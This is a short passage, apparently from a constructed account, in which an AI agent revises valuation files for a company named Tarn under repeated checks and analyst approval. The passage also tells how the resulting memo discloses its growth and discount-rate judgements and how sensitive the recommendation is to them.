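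The agent revises all three files, and the checks run again from the first gate. The comparison of repeated figures shows that the deck still values Tarn at $285.7 million. The agent corrects the slide, the checks run once more, and the analyst reads the changed passages and approves the new versions.

The memo lists the 7% growth rate and the 9% discount rate as judgements, with the agent's reasons and the analyst's comments. It also shows the committee that the value is now within 1% of the asking price, so a slightly lower discount rate would reverse the recommendation again.
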